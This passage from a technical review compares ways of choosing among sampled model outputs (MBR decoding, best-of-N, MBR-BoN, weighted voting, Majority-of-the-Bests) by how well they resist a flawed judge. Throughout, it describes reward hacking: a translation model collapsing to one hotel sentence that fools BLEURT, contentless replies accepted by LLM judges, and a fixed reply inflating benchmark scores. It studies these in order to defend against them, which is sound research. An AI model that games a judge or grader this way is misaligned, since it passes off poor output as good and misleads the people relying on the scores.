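Exploits may also resemble each other more than ordinary mistakes do, because the successful ones share whatever feature misleads the judge. That matters especially for MBR decoding, where a tight cluster can beat a larger, looser one. Suppose 30% of the samples are empty strings, and the other 70% are reasonable answers that have 40% of their words in common with one another. With word overlap as the utility function, the empty string's average utility is $0.30 \times 1 = 0.30$ and a reasonable answer's is $0.70 \times 0.40 = 0.28$, so the empty string wins despite being in the minority. It would get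 no votes in a vote over final answers, because it contains no answer to extract.

### A candidate that matches everything

A learned utility function may score an exploit as though it matched all the other samples, even when the exploit is rare and resembles none of them. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found such a case by training translation models to maximize the score of a learned metric. One of the metrics was BLEURT, which compares a translation with a reference. An English-to-German model trained to maximize BLEURT produced the same clumsy German sentence about a hotel's good location and helpful staff for 689 of 3,003 test sentences, regardless of the English input. For another 386, it produced the same sentence with one letter capitalized differently.

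BLEURT scores are mostly between 0 and 1. The hotel sentence scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against the reference "a", and 0.83 against a wish for sunshine. Yan and colleagues attribute these high scores partly to the training data, which contained many hotel reviews.

Suppose one such sentence turns up among 16 samples. The other 15 are good translations that score 0.75 against one another and 0.20 when the odd sentence is the pseudo-reference. The odd sentence scores 0.85 against each of them, and every sample scores 1 against itself. The averages are

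$$\text{good translation: } \frac{1 + 14(0.75) + 0.20}{16} = 0.73 \qquad \text{odd sentence: } \frac{1 + 15(0.85)}{16} = 0.86$$

MBR decoding returns the odd sentence even though no other sample resembles it. Drawing more good translations doesn't help, because the odd sentence also scores 0.85 against each new one.

It is useful to split the utility into a real match $m_{ij}$, an error $b_i$ that depends only on the candidate, and an error $e_{ij}$ that changes with the pseudo-reference:

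$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u(y_i, y_j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_{ij} + b_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e_{ij}$$

Averaging shrinks the last term if those errors are independent and zero on average, but it does not change $b_i$. A candidate with a large enough $b_i$ wins whenever it is sampled. If such candidates make up 1% of outputs, MBR decoding returns one with probability $1 - 0.99^N$, so it is no safer than best-of-N against this kind of exploit.

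An ordinary translation model would hardly ever produce the hotel sentence, which appeared only after training against BLEURT. The weakness also varies by metric. Training on COMET didn't cause such a collapse, although COMET can miss other errors, such as wrong numbers. But *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) notes that very bad candidates are frequent in the lists that MBR decoding has to rank, so it included random sentence pairs in the training data for its version of BLEURT.

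Language-model judges can have the same weakness. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave judges a correct reference answer and a reply with no content. Some judges accepted more than half of these replies, while others accepted under 1%.

It is easy to check for a candidate that the judge overrates against every reference. A real translation should score badly against an unrelated sentence, so a developer can score the selected candidate against a few unrelated references and reject it if the scores stay high.

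### Three roles for the judge

How much protection agreement gives depends on what the judge still does in the procedure.

| Role of the judge | Procedure | When a rare, overrated output wins |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Voting over final answers | Almost never, since no score enters the count |
| Compares pairs of outputs | MBR decoding with a learned utility function | When the judge overrates it against most pseudo-references |
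| Scores each output alone, with agreement added | Best-of-N with an agreement term, as in MBR-BoN | When its extra score exceeds what it loses on agreement |

When answers can be counted, voting gives the cleanest protection because it doesn't use the judge. MBR decoding with a learned utility function does use one, and the judge may treat flawed samples as correct references. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that when language-model judges used their own answers as references, they became less accurate on the questions they had answered wrongly, because they marked down correct responses that differed from theirs. MBR decoding uses many pseudo-references, which reduces this risk if most of them are right.

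### MBR decoding with language-model judges

In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Wu, Fernandes and colleagues make the most direct comparison of MBR decoding and best-of-N with the same judge. They used five Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and drew 30 candidates per prompt. The main judge was Prometheus-2-7B, a language model built for grading. It reads the prompt, a scoring rubric, a candidate and a reference, and gives a score from 1 to 5. It can also score a candidate without a reference, so it can be used for both methods.

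Wu and colleagues measured the results on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts and measures how often an answer beats one from GPT-4, with a correction for length. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations and scores answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4o graded the answers on both. The table shows the average change from greedy decoding across the five models.

| Selection method | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (percentage points) | MT-Bench score |
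|---|---|---|
| Longest candidate | −3.51 | −0.04 |
| MBR with word overlap (ROUGE-1) | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.50 | +0.08 |
| Best-of-N with Prometheus | +1.74 | +0.13 |
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.62 | +0.28 |
| Best-of-N with the Starling reward model | not reported | +0.34 |

With Prometheus, MBR decoding gained about twice as much as best-of-N. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on MT-Bench with five other judges, and MBR decoding had the higher average each time. The difference was largest with Llama-3-70B as the judge, where MBR decoding gained 0.41 and best-of-N gained 0.06.

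Best-of-N with Starling, a model trained to score outputs without a reference, did slightly better than MBR decoding with Prometheus. Wu and colleagues suggest that Starling may suit these benchmarks better, and that its continuous scores separate candidates to which Prometheus would give the same score, such as 4. Earlier work suggests that language-model judges are bad at scoring without a reference. If so, comparing best-of-N and MBR decoding with the same judge overstates the advantage of MBR decoding.

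There is little sign that agreement blocked any exploits in this study. When Wu and colleagues varied the number of candidates for Llama-2-70B, both consensus selection and best-of-N improved and then leveled off at around 20. Best-of-N's performance never fell, which would have been the sign of an exploited judge, so it probably did worse than consensus selection for another reason. They suggest that judges do better with a reference and that averaging reduces the effect of individual mistakes. The second explanation is closer to the argument for consensus as a defense, but averaging removes only the errors that vary from one pseudo-reference to the next.

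The result also doesn't isolate agreement, because the Prometheus rubric covers helpfulness, depth and level of detail, so a candidate can score highly on its own merits in every comparison. A test with two newer Llama 3.1 models comes closer to measuring agreement alone. The model itself read all 30 candidates and chose the most representative one, with instructions to ignore quality. This added 2.35 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 4.85 for MBR decoding with Prometheus. Agreement alone helped here, and the judge's opinion of quality seems to account for much of the additional gain from MBR decoding.

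Using GPT-4o as the grader is another limitation, because model graders can fail badly. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a single fixed reply, unrelated to any prompt, reached a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a score of 9.55 on MT-Bench. Nothing suggests that Wu and colleagues' outputs contained anything like this. A more realistic concern is that Prometheus and GPT-4o both give higher scores to the same surface features, in which case selecting with one would raise the other's grades without improving the text. Length alone doesn't explain the gains, since choosing the longest candidate lowered both scores. Wu and colleagues also report that MBR scores correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's, at 0.14 or less. But the judges that agreed more with GPT-4o generally produced larger gains, which would happen whether they were better judges or only shared its biases.

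A human study could settle this, but theirs was small. Volunteers compared 60 pairs of outputs from Llama-2-70B for each method. They preferred MBR decoding to greedy decoding 18 times, preferred greedy decoding 10 times and called 32 pairs equal. If there were no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly one time in five. Against greedy decoding, best-of-N won 13 times, lost 11 and tied 36. The volunteers did not compare MBR decoding with best-of-N directly. Wu and colleagues conclude that the study rules out reward hacking in their experiments, though they add that it could still arise in other settings. Sixty pairs per method are too few to support that conclusion. The results are better read as showing that, according to GPT-4o, MBR decoding made better use of these particular judges.

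### What agreement discards

An insight and an exploit that each appear in 1% of samples cannot be distinguished by frequency alone. With 128 samples, best-of-N with a perfect judge would find the insight 72% of the time, but a vote would almost never return it.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how much accuracy this loses on 150 recent competition-mathematics questions. They drew 16 responses per question from each of three open reasoning models. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, while at least one of the 16 responses was right 87.7% of the time. The correct answer was therefore available in 43% of the cases where the vote failed, and no selection method could have helped in the other 57%.

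More sampling tends to widen the gap. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) observed that voting accuracy levels off quickly while the chance that some sample is correct keeps rising. Making the samples more varied doesn't reliably help voting. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that variety helps best-of-N by making rare correct answers more likely to appear, but it helps a vote only if it makes the correct answer the most common one, and it can instead make a wrong answer the most common.

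Some of the loss is recoverable with evidence of another kind. Ma and Zhang had the same models write programs to solve each question, and replaced the vote when at least six of eight programs agreed on a different answer. This corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and broke none. Eight more rounds of ordinary reasoning rarely changed the outcome. (Some of the corrected answers may have been new, since a program can find an answer that none of the original 16 responses contained.)

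The loss is harder to measure in open-ended writing, but Wu and colleagues list as a limitation that the consensus answer may not be the best one.

Whether voting is worth the lost accuracy depends on the judge. Suppose a judge picks an exploit whenever one appears, and otherwise picks a correct response if there is one. By Ma and Zhang's figures, best-of-16 with this judge would beat the vote by 9.3 points if there were no exploits. If exploits made up 0.7% of the samples for every question, at least one would appear among 16 samples about 10.6% of the time, which is enough to cancel the advantage.

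## Adding agreement to the judge's score

A vote over final answers discards whatever the judge's scores reveal about quality, and best-of-N discards whatever the samples reveal about each other. *MBR-BoN*, a method from Jinnai and colleagues, uses both. It adds each output's average agreement with the samples to the judge's score:

$$y_{\text{MBR-BoN}}(x) = \underset{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; R(x,y) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u(y, y_j)$$

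The weight $\beta$ sets how many points of the judge's score one unit of agreement is worth. The method is best-of-N at $\beta = 0$ and approaches MBR decoding as $\beta$ grows without limit. Jinnai and colleagues use a neural network to turn each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Their utility function is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which runs from −1 to 1 and is highest when the embeddings point in the same direction.

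### A worked example

Suppose a judge scores three candidates. A has the highest score but resembles few of the samples, and C is the most typical.

| Candidate | Judge's score | Agreement | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 10 | Total at β = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 0.2 | **9.2** | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| B | 8.2 | 0.7 | 8.9 | **15.2** | 29.2 |
| C | 6.0 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 14.0 | **30.0** |

A scores 0.8 points higher than B but has 0.5 less agreement, so A wins when $\beta$ is below $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$. C has 0.1 more agreement than B but scores 2.2 points lower, so it wins only when $\beta$ is above $2.2/0.1 = 22$. B wins when $\beta$ is between 1.6 and 22.

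If A's score is high because the judge made a mistake, any $\beta$ between 1.6 and 22 correctly rejects A. Those values would also reject A if it were an unusual but excellent answer.

The protection is also limited, because a high enough judge score can outweigh any difference in agreement. At $\beta = 10$, B's extra agreement is worth 5 points, so A would still win if the judge scored it above 13.2. Average cosine similarities can't differ by more than 2, so an output scoring more than $2\beta$ above all the others wins regardless of agreement. This becomes more likely as the number of samples $N$ grows, because the agreement of a given output settles near a fixed value, while the largest error among the judge's scores keeps growing if those errors have no upper limit. A $\beta$ that works for 128 samples may therefore be too small for 10,000.

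### Why agreement measures closeness to the model

When developers train a model against a judge, they usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, on the theory that the judge is least reliable on unfamiliar outputs. MBR-BoN applies the same idea to selection. Jinnai and colleagues prove that the output with the highest average agreement also has the smallest Wasserstein distance to the samples.

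The proof is short. Imagine each of the $N$ samples as a place that holds $1/N$ of a pile of sand. A method that always returns $y$ corresponds to having all the sand at $y$. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan for moving the sand, counted as amount times distance. Finding that plan is normally an optimization problem, but here only one plan exists, because all the sand starts in the same place: carry $1/N$ of it from $y$ to each sample. The cost is the average distance from $y$ to the samples. If distance is one minus cosine similarity, then

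$$W(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - u(y,y_j)\bigr) = 1 - \text{average agreement}$$

Adding $\beta$ times the agreement is therefore the same as subtracting $\beta$ times the distance, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. (Jinnai and colleagues use $-u$ as the distance, which allows negative distances but gives the same order.)

This is an identity, so it can't show that typical outputs are better.

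Jinnai and colleagues found that high-agreement outputs lie near the center of the sample set, with a correlation between agreement and distance from the center that reached −0.85. This adds little to the proof, because both quantities come from the same embeddings and would be closely related for almost any set of texts.

In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) analyze what a randomized version of the method assumes about the judge. This version returns outputs with chosen probabilities instead of always returning one winner. They argue that subtracting the Wasserstein distance amounts to preparing for the worst case over a set of possible errors in the judge's scores. In this set, the errors on any two outputs differ by at most $\beta$ times the distance between the outputs.

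On this reading, MBR-BoN suits a judge whose errors change gradually with meaning. It is less suited to a judge whose score rises sharply when a stock phrase is added, because the phrase may barely change the embedding. Ichihara and colleagues didn't check whether real judges' errors stay within the limit. Their proof also requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, which cosine distance does not, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the version they ran.

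### The comparison with KL divergence

Training usually uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as a penalty, so it is the obvious alternative to agreement. For a method that always returns $y$, the KL divergence from the model is $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$. The KL version of best-of-N therefore adds $\beta \log p(y \mid x)$ to the judge's score, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also points out.

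Jinnai and colleagues object that KL divergence ignores meaning. It treats "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." as unrelated, even though their embeddings are nearly the same. They also cite a 2020 result by McAllester and Stratos that the number of samples needed to certify a large KL divergence grows exponentially with its size. This second objection matters little here, because the model's own probabilities give the divergence for a single known output exactly, without estimation.

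A bigger practical problem is that models assign higher probabilities to short texts. Ichihara and colleagues measured correlations between −0.85 and −0.92 between a response's length and its probability, so a KL penalty mainly favors short answers. The probabilities barely correlated with the gold judge's scores (−0.22 to 0.09).

In Jinnai and colleagues' own test, the KL version improved on best-of-N only marginally. It did much worse in Ichihara and colleagues' evaluation, winning as little as 13.9% of comparisons with best-of-N, but that figure exaggerates its weakness. At $\beta = 0$ the KL version is identical to best-of-N and would score 50%, and in every setting they evaluated, the best $\beta$ was the smallest they tried, 0.0001. Trying smaller values would have removed most of the loss, though it wouldn't necessarily have produced a gain.

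MBR-BoN also needs only the texts, whereas the KL version needs access to the model's probabilities.

### Results with a gold judge

Jinnai and colleagues evaluated MBR-BoN on 805 prompts from AlpacaFarm and 1,000 prompts from each of the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's human preference dataset. Two small language models, Mistral 7B and Dolly 3B, generated up to 128 responses per prompt. The judges were three public reward models, SHP-Large, SHP-XL and OASST. Their rank correlations with the gold judge, Eurus, ranged from 0.32 to 0.40.

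They chose the $\beta$ that gave the highest Eurus score at $N = 128$ on 1,000 other prompts from each dataset, then used it for every $N$.

| Dataset | β for SHP-Large | β for SHP-XL | β for OASST |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Helpfulness | 0.05 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Harmlessness | 2 | 2 | 20 |

Values of $\beta$ can't be compared across columns, because $\beta$ depends on the units of the judge's score. If a developer doubles every score, $\beta$ has to double too. The differences within a column matter more, because they show that a developer can't tune $\beta$ on one kind of prompt and assume it will work on another. For SHP-Large, the best value on harmlessness is 40 times the best value on helpfulness. For OASST, 20 was the largest value searched, so the true optimum may be higher.

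In most settings, Eurus scored MBR-BoN's outputs higher than those of best-of-N or MBR decoding. The judge used for selection scored them lower than best-of-N's outputs, as one would expect if MBR-BoN was rejecting outputs that this judge overrated. A wide range of $\beta$ values beat best-of-N, as in the worked example, and as few as 10 prompts were enough to find a good value.

In a smaller experiment, Jinnai and colleagues tested more directly whether the gain comes from resisting exploitation. They trained their own judges on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 AlpacaFarm comparisons and used a larger model trained on all 9,600 as the gold judge. MBR-BoN's advantage over best-of-N was largest with the least accurate judge and the most samples, the conditions under which best-of-N suffers most. With the judge trained on 4,000 comparisons, the two methods performed equally well.

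Changing the gold judge gave similar results. When SHP-Large selected the outputs and the closely related SHP-XL was the gold judge (rank correlation 0.66), the best $\beta$ was close to zero and agreement added almost nothing. With gold judges whose correlation with SHP-Large was only 0.20 to 0.29, the best $\beta$ was between 0.1 and 1.

### Training on the selected outputs

Developers also use best-of-N to produce training data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, without a separate reward model at that stage. Jinnai and colleagues built two sets of these pairs by sampling 128 responses per prompt, with OASST as the judge. In both sets, the rejected response was the lowest-scoring one. The preferred response was the best-of-N winner in one set and the MBR-BoN winner in the other.

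The researchers used all 9,690 AlpacaFarm training prompts and 5,000 from each part of hh-rlhf, and repeated the training three times. Eurus scored the Mistral models trained on outputs chosen by MBR-BoN higher than those trained on outputs chosen by best-of-N. GPT-4o graded answers to 300 test prompts per dataset, and its grades showed the same overall pattern.

Jinnai and colleagues suggest two reasons. The preferred responses were better according to Eurus, and they were also more typical of the model being trained, a property that other studies have linked to effective preference training. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because that would require preferred responses that matched MBR-BoN's in quality but not in typicality, or the reverse.

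### What the gold judge leaves open

Eurus scores were used both to choose $\beta$ and to grade the results. Tuning could therefore move the selection toward outputs that Eurus scores highly, including for any features it rewards too much. This differs from overfitting to a set of questions, because the test prompts were new. Best-of-N had no setting tuned this way at a given $N$.

No people rated the outputs, and Jinnai and colleagues say that a human evaluation would be desirable. It needn't be expensive, because most of the 128 responses to a prompt never win, whatever the value of $\beta$. As $\beta$ rises from zero, the winner changes only when another candidate's total overtakes it, which happens twice in the worked example. If 10 prompts are enough, people could choose $\beta$ by comparing a few responses for each, and other people could grade the results on new prompts.

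### When MBR-BoN fails to beat best-of-N

Ichihara and colleagues, who include all four MBR-BoN authors, repeated the comparison with more judges. They used the same three datasets, Mistral 7B, 128 responses per prompt and Eurus as the gold judge. The table shows how often Eurus scored MBR-BoN's choice above the best-of-N choice, counting ties as half a win. Each judge's rank correlation with Eurus is in parentheses.

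| Judge | AlpacaFarm | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 50.6% (0.39) | 52.1% (0.37) | 52.5% (0.39) |
| SHP-Large | 50.2% (0.29) | 62.2% (0.09) | 52.4% (0.38) |
| SHP-XL | 49.0% (0.35) | 57.1% (0.14) | 50.1% (0.50) |
| PairRM | 50.7% (0.33) | 50.0% (0.36) | 50.1% (0.34) |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 49.9% (0.62) | 49.9% (0.60) | 49.9% (0.75) |

MBR-BoN scored below 50% in four of the 15 settings and exactly 50% in one. Most of the other results are too close to 50% to tell which method is better. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is at most about 1.6 percentage points, and many ties would make it smaller. A result near 50% can also mean that the two methods usually picked the same response.

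The two clear gains are on harmlessness with the SHP judges, whose scores there were almost unrelated to Eurus's. With SHP-Large, even a single random response beat the best-of-128 choice 52.7% of the time. Ignoring this judge would therefore have helped, but that explains only part of the gain, since MBR decoding, which also ignores the judge, won 57.4% of the time and MBR-BoN won 62.2%. The judge's scores evidently still contained some useful information once agreement had removed the worst choices.

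RM-Mistral-7B, the most accurate judge, is the opposite case. MBR decoding won only 6% to 15% of comparisons against best-of-N selection by this judge, so replacing the scores of such a good judge with agreement would be a serious mistake. MBR-BoN avoided such losses because tuning kept the agreement term from changing the outcome much.

The win rate of the randomized version, the one the theory covers, never exceeded 51.2%. On harmlessness with SHP-Large, this version lost nearly all of MBR-BoN's gain.

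Ichihara and colleagues also tried a rule that measures no agreement at all. It selects the output with the highest value of

$$R(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Although they call this length regularization, the penalty is largest for short outputs, so the rule favors longer ones. It had a higher win rate than MBR-BoN in nine settings, a lower one in five and the same in one. They report that it never did worse than best-of-N, but their results include one setting at 49.9%.

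A simple length bonus raised the gold judge's scores about as reliably as MBR-BoN did, which complicates the case for agreement. Mistral's shorter answers may really have been worse, but reward models often overrate length, and Eurus may too. Small gains on Eurus's scale are therefore weak evidence of better answers. MBR-BoN's two large gains are stronger evidence, since the length bonus reached only 54.8% and 54.2% in the same settings.

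### Drawing fewer samples

The defense that takes the least compute is to keep $N$ small enough that best-of-N stops before quality starts to fall. Jinnai and colleagues note that a smaller $N$ also reduces the improvement. However, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is close to the best that any method can do using only samples and their scores.

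They measure success by win rate, meaning how often the selected output beats an ordinary output from the model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the judge ranks two typical outputs in the wrong order. (Ties count as half an error when only one of the two rankings has them.) Compared with any better policy $\pi^\star$, best-of-N loses at most, up to a constant factor,

$$N \varepsilon \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \;+\; \mathcal{E}_{M}(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

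The first term is the damage from exploiting the judge, and it grows with $N$. In the second term, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model, and $\mathcal{E}_M$ is the share of $\pi^\star$'s probability that exceeds $M$ times the model's probability. The second term shrinks as $N$ grows, because more samples can include outputs the model rarely produces.

The guarantee needs a much better judge than those in the experiments above. If scores follow a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.40 means the judge misorders about 36% of pairs. Ignoring the unknown constant, the first term then passes 1, the largest possible loss, at $N = 3$. With an error rate of 1%, it passes 1 at about $N = 22$.

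Win rate also doesn't measure how bad a loss is. A disastrous output and a slightly inferior one each count as one loss. Sriraman and Block show that a small $\varepsilon$ doesn't limit how much average quality can drop.

### Choosing less greedily

*Soft best-of-N* replaces the strict choice of the highest score with a weighted lottery. As Khalaf and colleagues describe it, output $i$ wins with probability

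$$\frac{e^{\lambda R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\lambda R(x,y_j)}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ every sample is equally likely to be chosen, and as $\lambda$ grows the selection approaches best-of-N. For the three candidates in the worked example, $\lambda = 1$ gives A a 67% chance, B 30% and C 3%. If the top-scored output is overrated, it is still the most likely choice at every positive $\lambda$. Soft selection therefore reduces the damage from an overrated output without identifying it. It works best if the judge's ranking is roughly right and only the extreme scores are suspect.

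Khalaf and colleagues also propose *best-of-Poisson*, which runs best-of-N with N set to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. It has only one parameter to set, and when scores are uniformly distributed, it comes very close to the best possible trade-off between a high score and a small KL divergence. Their tuning procedure, HedgeTune, finds the setting that maximizes true quality. Like choosing $\beta$, this requires some outputs with trusted scores.

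Sriraman and Block's own remedy is simpler. It draws $N$ samples, keeps the top $N/M$ (rounded up) by the judge's score, and returns one of those at random. With $N = 128$ and $M = 16$, it picks from the top eight. They derive the method by penalizing $\mathcal{E}_M$ instead of KL divergence. In the limit of many samples, no output becomes more than $M$ times as likely as it was under the model.

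Best-of-N returns the 1% exploit from the previous section 15% of the time with 16 samples and 72% of the time with 128. Picking from the top sixteenth returns it about 16% of the time with 128 samples. Drawing more samples doesn't change that rate, but the method still returns the exploit about as often as best-of-16 does.

In this example, MBR-BoN never selects the exploit if $\beta$ is large enough to offset the exploit's extra score, and otherwise selects it whenever it appears. The result therefore depends on the size of the error, unlike with a random pick from the top sixteenth, which uses only the ranking. Sriraman and Block still expect ordinary best-of-N to remain dominant where developers don't need performance to hold steady as $N$ grows, because their own method, like MBR-BoN, has a parameter to tune.

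### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty for outputs that look unfamiliar to the judge, a method they call *caution*. A reward model computes internal features of a response before it produces a score. They train a second, smaller network to predict those features on ordinary responses from the language model. At selection time, a large prediction error suggests that the response is unlike the training examples, and its score drops:

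$$R(x,y) - \lambda \,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the judge's internal features and $P$ is the predicted ones. The method assumes that the judge makes mistakes mainly on unfamiliar responses and that prediction error can detect those responses. MBR-BoN compares a response with other responses to the same prompt, while caution compares it with what the network learned from many prompts.

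Yu and colleagues used OASST as the judge and trained the predictor only on GSM8K prompts. They tested it on GSM8K, the harder MATH-500 problems, and BigBench-Hard. The table gives accuracy with 512 samples.

| Task | Judge alone | Penalty alone | Judge and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | **81.1%** |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | **11.9%** | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | **22.1%** | 11.0% |

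On GSM8K, the combination also peaked higher than best-of-N, at 82.6% against 79.3%. Adding the penalty therefore does more than prevent the decline, since it would help even a developer who had tuned $N$ perfectly. On the two harder tasks, ignoring the judge's score and picking the most familiar response worked best.

The features have to come from the judge. When the predictor was trained to match the features of a randomly initialized network instead, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 samples never rose above 74.9%. Larger predictors matched the judge's features more closely but selected slightly worse answers, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well.

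Some of the gain may come from formatting. In the laundry problem described earlier, the penalty moved a wrong response from first place in the judge's ranking to 996th out of 1,000, and Yu and colleagues think the likely reason is that it didn't follow the answer format. A response that follows the format but contains an arithmetic error could look entirely familiar.

Yu and colleagues' main experiments don't include MBR-BoN, and Sriraman and Block's analysis is theoretical. Ichihara and colleagues compared MBR-BoN with the KL and length penalties, but not with caution or a random pick from the top scores. The published figures don't allow an indirect comparison, because the caution experiments used questions with checkable answers and the MBR-BoN experiments used open-ended prompts.

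With many utility functions, the computation MBR-BoN needs grows with $N^2$, which is why Yu and colleagues call it impractical even for moderate $N$. Cosine similarity, however, allows averaging the pseudo-references first instead of comparing every pair, and the result is exact if every embedding is scaled to length 1. Even with the pairwise computation, Jinnai and colleagues needed only 2 seconds to measure agreement among 128 responses that had taken 134 seconds to generate.

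## Combining votes with judge scores when answers can be counted

When a task has a short final answer, a developer can combine votes with a judge's scores by adding up the scores of all outputs that give the same answer. An answer that many outputs share can then outscore one from a single output that the judge overrated.

### Weighted voting

In *weighted voting*, each output votes for its final answer and the judge's score sets how much the vote counts:

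$$a_{\text{WV}}(x) = \underset{a}{\arg\max} \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} R(x, y_i)$$

If every output had the same positive score, this would be self-consistency.

Suppose a model writes ten outputs for a math problem. One has a wrong answer that the judge scores at 0.95 (the outlier), four have the correct answer and score about 0.9, and five share another wrong answer and score 0.4 (the popular error). Best-of-N returns the outlier, and a plain vote returns the popular error. Weighted voting returns the correct answer, but either of two small changes to the scores would make it fail.

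| Answer | Copies | Score of each | Total | Total if the outlier scores 4 | Total after subtracting 1 from every score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | **4.0** | **−0.05** |
| Correct answer | 4 | 0.9 | **3.6** | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| Popular error | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |

In the first change, one inflated score outweighs four good ones, which can happen with any judge whose scores have no upper limit. The second change shifts every score by a constant, which doesn't affect which answer best-of-N picks. But once scores are negative, each additional vote lowers an answer's total. Bradley–Terry training doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't fix where zero lies.

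Negative scores may explain a result in *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025). On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, plain voting was right 76% to 79% of the time with three models, but weighted voting with a reward model called GRM was right only 36% to 55% of the time. Weighted voting with another reward model, ArmoRM, did slightly better than plain voting on the same test.

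Converting scores to a scale from 0 to 1 removes negative weights and limits each output to at most one vote. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that weighted voting can still fail, even when the judge is perfectly accurate. If a mediocre answer deserves 0.5 and the best answer deserves 1, the mediocre one gets the higher total whenever it appears more than twice as often.

### Majority-of-the-Bests

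Rakhsha and colleagues' own method, *Majority-of-the-Bests*, uses only the judge's ranking:

1. Generate $N$ outputs and score each one.
2. Draw a group of $m$ outputs at random, putting each back before the next draw, so the same output can appear twice.
3. Keep the highest-scoring output in the group.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and return the answer that wins the most groups.

Statisticians call this kind of resampling *bootstrapping*. It imitates running best-of-$m$ many times over, without generating or scoring any new outputs.

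With groups of three in the example, the outlier wins every group that contains it, or $1 - 0.9^3 = 27\%$ of groups. The correct answer wins when the group has no outlier and at least one correct output, which has probability $0.9^3 - 0.5^3$, or 60%. The popular error wins only if it fills all three places. The correct answer therefore wins the vote, and would still win if the outlier's score were raised to 4 or 4,000.

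| Group size | Outlier | Correct answer | Popular error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | **50%** |
| 2 | 19% | **56%** | 25% |
| 3 | 27% | **60%** | 13% |
| 6 | 47% | **52%** | 2% |
| 7 | **52%** | 47% | 1% |
| 10 | **65%** | 35% | 0.1% |

Groups of one reproduce the plain vote, and groups of ten reproduce best-of-N. The second failure is general. When the groups are as large as the original sample, the chance that a group contains the top-scored output is

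$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^N \ge 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%$$

and that output wins every group it enters. Its answer therefore has a majority before anyone counts the other groups, and the resampling has achieved nothing. Rakhsha and colleagues either set $m$ to about $\sqrt{N}$ or choose it automatically, by trying a series of sizes and picking the one where the groups' results change least from one size to the next. Both came close to the best accuracy available from any fixed schedule they tried.

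The thousands of draws are also unnecessary. If the outputs are ranked from worst (1) to best ($N$), the output at rank $k$ wins a group with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^m - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^m$$

Majority-of-the-Bests is thus a weighted vote in which the weights depend on rank instead of score. With 128 outputs and groups of 11, the top output has a weight of about 8%, however high its score.

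The argument for voting among the winners is that the result of best-of-N is partly random. On one math question that Rakhsha and colleagues examined, the model was right 30% of the time, and best-of-N's success rate never passed 80%, even with large samples. Of 500 math questions, about 175 had a best-of-64 success rate between 10% and 90%. If the correct answer is the most likely winner, choosing the most likely winner is better than running best-of-N once.

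The same reasoning shows that Majority-of-the-Bests can also do worse than best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues analyze a true-or-false question where the judge's score is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, plus exponentially distributed noise. With a mean noise of 1 and unlimited samples, a model that is right 30% of the time succeeds 54% of the time under best-of-N and always under Majority-of-the-Bests. If the model is right 25% of the time, those success rates fall to 48% and zero.

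The method also resists a lone exploit much better than a common one. With 128 outputs in groups of 11, eight exploits (6%) are enough to win most groups if they share the same wrong answer and outrank everything else. The earlier example of a plain vote required 37.5%. If the group size grows with $\sqrt{N}$, larger samples lower this threshold. With 10,000 outputs in groups of 100, only 0.7% need to contain the exploit. The method filters out accidental errors in the judge's ranking, but it doesn't correct a judge that reliably ranks some kind of wrong answer first.

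### How it performed

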